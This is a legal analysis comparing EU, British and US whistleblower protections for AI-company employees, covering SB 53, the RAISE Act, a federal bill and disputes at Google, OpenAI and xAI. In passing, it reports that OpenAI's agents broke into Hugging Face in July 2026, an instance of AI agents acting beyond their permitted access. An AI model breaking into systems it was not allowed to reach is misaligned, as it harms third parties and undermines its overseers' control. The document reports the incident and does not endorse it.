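*Kong* is much harder to defend, because it is almost impossible to report that safety work has failed without implying that someone did it badly. An evaluator can reduce the risk by writing "the tests contain no prompts in Chinese" instead of "your team does not understand testing". Kong's email was already close to that standard, so careful wording offers only limited protection. She would have had a better chance under the Directive's presumption, because the bank could hardly have shown that its decision was unrelated to her report.

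### Why documents decided *Woodall v. Google*

Victoria Woodall held a senior sales post at Google's British company. In August 2022 she told her manager that a client had complained about another Google manager's sexually explicit remarks at a business lunch. Google investigated and dismissed that manager. Woodall said her own manager then took away a successful client account, demoted her on an internal project and lowered her performance rating. She also described a wider "boys' club" culture.

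Google accepted that the report was a protected disclosure, but Woodall lost every claim in March 2026. According to VinciWorks' *Woodall v Google* (2026), the tribunal found too little evidence that her disclosure had influenced the later decisions. Google produced records of its reasons and evidence that it had planned some of the decisions before she reported anything. It had also made about 26 people in the division redundant, including the manager she accused of retaliation. The tribunal noted that she had said little about a wider culture in her first report.

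The Google UK whistleblower case supports the conclusion that an employee who was right about the wrongdoing may have no records to show why her rating fell, whereas large companies routinely record their decisions. WhistleblowersUK's *Google UK whistleblower case exposes systemic failures in worker protections* (2026) goes further than the case supports by treating the result as evidence that the courts protect whistleblowers inadequately.

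Suspicious timing helps to prove retaliation but is seldom enough on its own. Elena Bibescu, an accountant, questioned the credentials of a subcontractor who reviewed her work, and her employer dismissed her three days later. Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited* reports that in 2026 the appeal tribunal let stand a finding that she was dismissed for her performance. An employer also has a strong defence if the decision-maker did not know about the disclosure. Solicitors Journal's *Southam v Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* describes a complaint about a refused secondment that failed partly for this reason.

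Employers lose when their explanation does not match their own records. A school gave its former caretaker, Mr Steward, a reference that described him as failing in almost every part of his job. While he worked there, it had not considered his shortcomings serious enough to act on. The tribunal rejected the school's explanation and found that his disclosures had materially influenced the reference, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Can two negative references for a school caretaker amount to whistleblowing detriments?*

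### A tester dismissed for "mishandling information"

In a hypothetical case, a safety tester has worked at an AI company for three years. On 1 September 2026 she reports through the internal channel that the company has put a model on the EU market without the evaluations that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. To write the report, she copied test records to her own laptop, which company policy forbids. On 22 September the company dismisses her for mishandling information.

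If the employee works in the Dublin, Paris or Berlin office, the court presumes retaliation once she produces the report, the company's acknowledgement and the dismissal letter. The company will defend the dismissal with its policy and a log of what she copied. She can answer that the Directive lets whistleblowers copy the evidence they need, so the company should lose if she copied only the test records. If she also copied customer files, the company has a genuine complaint, but it must still persuade the judge that it would have dismissed someone who had copied the same files and reported nothing.

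In London, the company has to prove its reason for the dismissal because she has more than two years' service, but the tribunal does not start from a presumption of retaliation. It will want to know why she was dismissed three weeks after her report, though in Bibescu's case the gap was only three days. British law also has no equivalent of the Directive's rule on copying, so the company can argue, as in *Bolton School*, that it punished her for the copying and not for the report. If the tribunal finds that managers were angry about the report but more worried about the files, her whistleblowing dismissal claim fails, whereas in Dublin she would probably win on the same finding.

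She would still have two other claims in London. If her report influenced the decision to investigate or suspend her, she can bring a detriment claim over that decision. She may also have a claim for ordinary unfair dismissal, for example if the company never asked why she had copied the records or never considered giving her a warning instead.

The same documents would probably decide the case in either place:

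| Document | It helps the tester if | It helps the company if |
|---|---|---|
| The first request to check what she had copied | A manager made it after reading her report. | An automatic alert led to it before she reported anything. |
| Managers' messages from 1 to 22 September | They discuss her report and her dismissal together. | They mention only the files, or the writers did not know about the report. |
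| Records of other staff who copied files | They received a warning. | They also lost their jobs. |
| The log of what she copied | It lists only records that support her report. | It lists customer data or model weights. |
| Drafts of the dismissal letter | The reason changed from one draft to the next. | The reason stayed the same throughout. |
| Her earlier reviews and warnings | Nobody had complained about how she handled information. | The company had already warned her about it. |

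She can ask for some of this before she sues. British and EU data protection law normally requires a company to give people a copy of their personal data within a month of a request. That includes many messages about her, though not confidential legal advice. British tribunals can also order an employer to hand over relevant documents. German courts have much narrower powers to do so, which makes the Directive's presumption more valuable there.

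An employee who reports an AI concern should keep the report, the acknowledgement that it was received, and dated notes of what people told her. She should not copy whole folders in case they prove useful, because that could be genuine misconduct, which the company could use to justify its treatment of her.

### What a successful employee receives

Rules on remedies vary more than rules on proof. The Directive requires full compensation and access to interim relief, but leaves the details to each state.

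| Country | Urgent steps after a dismissal | Can she get her job back? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Apply for interim relief within seven days. | A tribunal can order it, but an employer that refuses only has to pay more. | No cap for whistleblowing or belief discrimination. For ordinary unfair dismissal, a year's pay or about £123,500, whichever is lower. |
| Germany | Challenge the dismissal in court within three weeks. | Yes. A void dismissal leaves the contract in force, usually with back pay. | If a court ends the contract instead, usually up to 12 months' pay. Whistleblowers can also claim financial losses, but the statute gives nothing for distress. |
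| France | Ask the labour court for a fast-track order. | Yes, if the dismissal is void. | At least six months' pay if she does not return, with no cap. The ordinary scale stops at 20 months. |
| Ireland | Apply to the Circuit Court for interim relief within 21 days. | Yes, if the tribunal orders it. | Up to five years' pay for whistleblowers and two years' for other unfair dismissals. |
| Netherlands | Ask a court to annul the dismissal within two months. | Yes. | "Fair compensation" instead of the job, with no cap. |
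| Switzerland | Object in writing before the notice period ends, then sue within 180 days after the job ends. | No. | Up to six months' pay for an abusive dismissal. |

Interim relief is the most useful British remedy and the easiest to miss. If a tribunal thinks a whistleblowing dismissal claim has a good chance of success, it can order the employer to take the employee back until the full hearing, or at least to keep paying her. She does not have to repay the money if she later loses. But she has only seven days to apply, usually before she has seen any of the employer's documents. Employees cannot apply for interim relief in ordinary unfair dismissal or belief claims.

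Before a case is decided, a French judge can order the employer to advance the whistleblower's legal costs and, if her finances have seriously worsened, some money to live on.

Caps on compensation matter a great deal in AI because so much of the pay is in shares. Suppose a researcher with three years' service earns 200,000 a year in the local currency and loses a year's salary and 500,000 in unvested shares. A British tribunal could in principle award a whistleblower the whole 700,000. For an ordinary unfair dismissal, it could award about 123,500, plus a small basic award. The ordinary French scale would allow about 67,000, and a Swiss court could award at most 100,000 for the abusive dismissal.

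The Employment Rights Act 2025 will close the British gap in January 2027 by removing the cap on compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal. This will help people who, like Kong, cannot prove that their disclosure was the principal reason for their dismissal but can show that the employer acted unfairly. Olivier Argence-Lafon, an underwriter who alleged fraud, lost his whistleblowing claims but won on unfair dismissal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate*. His employer had never investigated whether the performance targets he missed were fair.

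A tribunal can reduce the award if the employer might have dismissed the person fairly anyway. In *Mr Alan Smith v InvestCloud Limited*, the Employment Tribunal put that chance at 50%. This was another case in which the whistleblowing claim failed and the ordinary unfair dismissal claim succeeded. British tribunals can also reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to 25% if she did not act in good faith.

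Large awards can take years. Jhuti lost her job in 2014, and a tribunal awarded her more than £2.3 million in 2023. Royal Mail then appealed the award. Reinstatement can also be ineffective. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Iacob Guja in 2008, the Moldovan prosecutor's office reinstated him, gave him no real work and dismissed him again within two weeks.

The Strasbourg court awards little money. It gave Brigitte Heinisch €10,000 for distress and €5,000 for costs, which is close to what Guja received and less than Raphaël Halet did. She received more in Germany, where she used the ruling to reopen her case and settled with her former employer in 2012 for €90,000.

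### How often whistleblowers suffer and how often they win

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. The figures are ranges because the sources were unclear on some cases. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half and helped the careers of at least 17%.

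These figures are weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary employee. The sample is small and includes only well-known cases, 73% of them American. Retaliation can make a case well known, which would raise the figures. The sample also leaves out people whose warnings nobody acted on, and they may have fared worse.

The best recent figures on legal claims come from Ireland. Lewis Silkin's *The Penalisation Paradox* (2026) examined every decision on retaliation short of dismissal that the Workplace Relations Commission, the Irish employment tribunal, issued in 2025 and most of 2026. Only two of the 115 claims succeeded, although the burden of proof in such claims has been on the employer since January 2023. Lewis Silkin also cites research by Milán Paradela and Kierans on a wider range of whistleblower claims, in which 10.3% of 428 decisions from 2015 to 2026 favoured the worker.

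The reversed burden of proof helps a worker only after she has shown the Irish tribunal an act of retaliation and the harm it caused. She may also have to defend the disclosure itself if the employer disputes it. Just over a third of the 61 claims heard in 2025 failed at these early stages, many because the worker's complaint was really a personal grievance. A tester who reports a missing safety evaluation in writing and then loses her job should pass these stages easily.

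Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises employers, infers from the low success rate that many claims are misconceived. Settlements may also explain part of that rate. New claims rose from 136 in 2024 to 474 in 2025, but many never reach a hearing, and an employer with a weak defence has good reason to pay before a judge rules against it. More whistleblowers therefore obtain something than the two who won, but nobody publishes how much the others received.

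## Employees of American laboratories

The legal protection employees have when they speak out generally depends on where they work, rather than where the company has its headquarters. A safety researcher in San Francisco may have very different rights from a colleague in Dublin who does the same job for the same company. The researcher in San Francisco has to rely on American statutes, most of which protect only reports to the government or to someone inside the company.

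### Which country's law applies

An American company may specify in an employment contract that California law governs it, but under Article 8 of the EU's Rome I Regulation, this cannot deprive an employee of protection that she could not waive under the law of the country where she habitually works. Such protection normally includes rules on unfair dismissal and whistleblowing, so a researcher in Dublin or Paris keeps it. Britain retained the regulation after leaving the EU, and the Employment Rights Act generally covers people who work in Britain regardless of which law their contract names. EU and British rules also let employees sue where they habitually work, even if their contract sends disputes to California.

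Shares complicate matters because the American parent company usually grants them under a separate agreement. In *Petter v. EMC Europe* (2015), an employee of a British subsidiary had received stock from the parent under an agreement that required disputes to be heard in Massachusetts. When he left for a competitor, the parent sued in Massachusetts to cancel the awards. The English Court of Appeal granted an injunction against those proceedings because he was entitled to have the dispute heard in England. An English judge might still have to apply American law to the share agreement.

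Someone who works remotely from Lisbon for a team in San Francisco habitually works in Portugal and normally has Portuguese protection. A Californian who spends a month in the London office does not acquire a new habitual place of work. If an engineer divides the year between two countries, a court will look at where she does most of her work or which place she uses as a base. The court may also apply another country's law if the contract is clearly more closely connected with that country. Under the same principles, a Google DeepMind researcher in California cannot normally use British whistleblowing law just because DeepMind is based in London.

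Employees in the United States can send reports to the EU's AI Office, but American law may not protect them if they do. California's general whistleblower statute covers breaches of American federal, state and local law, so it does not cover a report that alleges only a breach of the AI Act. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers confidential disclosures to American officials and to lawyers, but not to EU officials. An engineer in San Francisco who attaches secret test records to a report to Brussels could therefore lose her job and face a lawsuit. It would be safer to ask an American lawyer first whether the same facts breach American law.

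### Dismissal without a reason

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time and for any reason that the law does not forbid. A company that dislikes a researcher's post about AI risk can dismiss her for it. The First Amendment protects speech from the government but not from private employers, and American courts have not developed an equivalent of the positive obligation under the European Convention.

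A few state laws restrict employers. Connecticut extends constitutional free speech protection to private employees, within limits. California forbids employers to control employees' political activities. The California law could help someone dismissed for signing the July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies called for slower development, since asking the government to act is political. It would be less useful to someone who only criticised her own company's products.

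No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has passed separate statutes for industries such as railways and food, but not for AI. Some other federal laws can still help AI staff:

- Securities law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a company misled investors, for example about the safety of its products. The SEC can also pay them a reward, and it forbids agreements that obstruct such reports. OpenAI staff relied on that rule in 2024 when their lawyers complained about the company's exit agreements.
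- Laws on government contractors protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or the company's own investigators. Several AI companies have Pentagon contracts, though a company could argue that the danger must have something to do with the contract.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides the immunity for confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers. It applies only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

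Courts in many states also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy. LawAI warns that it is hard to predict when a judge will find such a violation.

### Reports of illegality in California

California is the most important state because most companies that develop the most advanced models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the law was broken but does not have to report internally first. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it can protect safety evaluators, some of whom Irish law could exclude.

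The rules of proof favor employees. Once an employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. British law protects her only if the report was the main reason for the dismissal. Employees generally have three years to sue but only one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

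Section 1102.5 does not cover independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or dangers that break no law. California tried to deal with the second gap in 2025.

### California's frontier AI law

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

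Because of this duty, a large developer in California that breaks its published safety framework breaks state law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee can therefore report it under section 1102.5. In Europe, an employee has to connect the broken promise with a separate legal duty, such as Article 55 of the AI Act. The California protection also applies if the company publishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident on time. However, the framework may be too vague to break, and the company can lawfully change it if it publishes its reasons.

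SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that break no law. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, a "covered employee" may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. A member of a safety team would normally qualify. LawAI thinks a broad reading could also include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could exclude most safety staff who do not deal with catastrophic risks.

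A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
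- escape the control of its developer or user

Under this definition, an evaluator who sees a 3% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people has a fairly good argument that the risk is "material", whereas in Britain she would have to argue that the harm is "likely". But if she is certain that a model will injure 30 people, she has no claim under this part of SB 53. She also has no claim if the model helps criminals plan cyberattacks that they carry out themselves, however much damage the attacks do. LawAI adds that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count.

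Section 1107.1 protects an employee who reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with power to investigate, but not one who goes to a newspaper or an outside safety organisation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report.

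An employee can use this channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI notes that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard could lose her job and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified her.

An employee who sues can ask for an urgent order against the retaliation while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking out, and an appeal does not suspend the order. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. The smaller fine is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

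Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and all employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators removed most of these people from the bill's protections between 2 and 5 September 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower definition concerning. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that protecting too many people would make it easier to misuse the law against companies and expose their trade secrets.

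Gandhi's argument supports limits on what employees can disclose and to whom, but it hardly explains why a contractor who tests a model should have less protection than an employee working alongside them, since both would be sending the information in confidence to the same Attorney General.

The law lets covered employees report a danger from a foreseeable risk, including the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it says that, apart from predictions of a rogue AI, safety warnings are protected only after someone has been harmed. Most "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to help determine which employees are covered.

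LawAI also finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, according to Counsel Stack. This should provide the first evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

### New York's broader protection

An AI researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law is better protected in New York than in San Francisco. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 victims and no list of ways in which the harm must happen. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, but normally must try to notify the employer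 before going to a public body. Illinois also protects employees who report such dangers.

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Section 740 still governs retaliation, but the RAISE Act will create new duties whose breach an employee can report.

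On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). They can do so through a confidential online portal. Mondaq lists the laws James may enforce, including New York's data security statute and the federal law against computer hacking. In November she set up a specialist unit to enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

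The invitation does not itself protect anyone from retaliation. A covered employee in San Francisco who uses the New York portal to report a danger that breaks no law might not be protected by SB 53, because "the Attorney General" in that law means California's. It would be safer to send the report to California's Attorney General as well, preferably first.

New York City is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a portion of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). These rewards could compensate people for lost company shares and damaged careers, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing, because there would be no fine.

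Congress could also remove some of the state laws that employees now rely on. A draft federal package would displace state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. General whistleblower statutes might survive, but an employee in California could no longer report a breach of SB 53 if its duties had disappeared. She would need a federal duty to replace them and a statute that protected reports about it.

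### Speaking out together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. They can complain to the press as well as to the company. The Act does not cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors, and employees have six months to file a charge.

The main difficulty for AI staff is that the action has to concern their interests as employees. Engineers have a good case if they protest together against dangerous deadlines or a rule that forbids them to discuss working conditions. Their case is weaker if they protest because a model might endanger humanity, since they share that interest with everyone else. They can strengthen it if they connect the two interests, for example by demanding a right to refuse work on a release that hasn't had its safety tests.

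In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court allowed a broadcaster to dismiss technicians who had distributed leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes during a pay dispute, because the leaflets did not mention the dispute. Employees who sign an open letter calling their company's chatbot dangerous, without mentioning their own working conditions, risk lawful dismissal for the same reason.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

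Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would give AI staff in all states the same minimum protection. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting one of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI
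- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a responsible person within the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with double back pay and compensation. She would have at least six years to file a claim, and no contract could waive her rights or force her into private arbitration. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while respecting employers' legitimate interests.

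In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. This is a serious problem for AI, because a company will usually have run some test or added some safeguard. The wording is easy to fix, since the law that protects federal civil servants requires them to show only the danger.

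Gitau and colleagues also criticise the bill for omitting breaches of state law, although states have passed most of the American rules on AI safety. A researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law unless the facts also showed a federal breach or a danger the company had failed to respond to. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect staff of outside evaluation organisations, people who go public after official channels fail, and employees whose visas depend on their job. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and a presumption of retaliation if the company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report.

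Companies have reason to resist some of these protections. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let competitors obtain secrets by hiring the people who know them, and could give dangerous information to people who would misuse it. That concern applies mainly to public disclosure, and the current bill protects only reports to the authorities and within the company, so the risk is small.

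Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

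### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk that people will lose control of AI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

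KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the accounts the three gave on X. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

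In a joint letter, the researchers said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They also denied leaking information to the press. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they worry former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

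OpenAI says a thorough investigation found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The company said it encouraged internal criticism, supported the letter's recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

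Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has refused to give details, so its explanation cannot be checked. It may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish a personnel investigation, as the blog thezvi, which largely sides with the researchers, accepts. The researchers' prominence as critics makes retaliation plausible, but it does not show that they followed the rules on information.

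Democratic congressman Greg Casar said he would demand transparency from OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. No legal action by any of the three had been reported by early December 2026. They may still have time to sue, and American employment disputes can also go to private arbitration, which may never become public.

### Talks with an outside evaluator

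Suppose that OpenAI did dismiss the researchers for talking to METR. The table shows how far American law could protect those talks.

| Law | Who can receive a protected disclosure | Could it cover talks with METR? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Government agencies, superiors, and staff who can investigate or correct the problem | No, because METR is none of these. |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and covered employees who can investigate | No. |
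| Federal contractor laws | Congress, various officials, courts, and responsible staff at the company | No. |
| National Labor Relations Act | Anyone, if employees act together over their working conditions | Only if the talks concerned those conditions. |
| Public policy claims in California | No fixed list | Possibly, but the argument is new. |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress, and responsible staff at the company | No. |

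To support the public policy claim, the researchers could argue that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and that punishing staff for speaking openly to those evaluators defeats the purpose of this rule. OpenAI could answer that legislators listed who could receive protected disclosures and left evaluators out. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, though a judge might be more sympathetic to an employee whom the company had assigned to help the evaluator and then dismissed for being candid.

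The researchers would have a better claim if they had reported a breach of the law within OpenAI. If one of them had told a manager that the company was violating its published framework, section 1102.5 would cover that report. He would then have to show only that the report contributed to his dismissal. General arguments for more safety work, or for keeping models' reasoning easy to monitor, would not be enough.

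If all three had worked in OpenAI's Dublin office for more than a year, OpenAI would have had to prove a substantial reason for each dismissal and show that it had acted reasonably. On request, it would also have had to state the main grounds in writing within 14 days. Korbak could have found out what he was supposed to have said to METR, and a tribunal could have considered whether a warning would have been enough. Wang could have relied on the same rules without showing that she was a whistleblower.

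Irish whistleblowing law could also cover some of the talks. The Irish Act treats a disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if the worker makes it under a procedure that the employer has authorised. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate and had made Korbak the technical contact, so he could argue that his communications in that role met this condition. They would also have to contain information tending to show wrongdoing, such as a danger to people's safety or a breach of the law. A technical explanation of how to read the records would probably not qualify, but a warning that the company had left out incriminating records might. If a communication did qualify, the court would presume that the dismissal was retaliation.

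If Korbak had gone beyond what OpenAI authorised, he would have had to meet Ireland's much stricter conditions for disclosing information to outsiders. If OpenAI could prove that any of the three had passed on secrets unrelated to the investigation, it might have won in Dublin too, but it would have had to produce its evidence, which nobody has yet required it to do in California.

### The lawsuit against xAI

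On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it in a California state court. Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for repeatedly warning his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in its chatbot, Grok. He says he warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He had been due to present his concerns to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

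Kim also says the dismissal cost him shares. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that he wants compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, acted unlawfully. No ruling on his allegations had been reported by early December 2026.

Kim cannot rely on SB 53 because xAI dismissed him before the law took effect. Under section 1102.5, his complaints to supervisors count as disclosures, but he must show that he had reasonable cause to believe they revealed a breach of the law. His warnings about discrimination may be easier to connect with an existing law than those about weapons. If the same thing happened today, the weapons warnings could be easier to connect, because a warning that Grok might give expert-level help with a biological weapon could fall directly under SB 53, provided the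 engineer's job included managing such risks.
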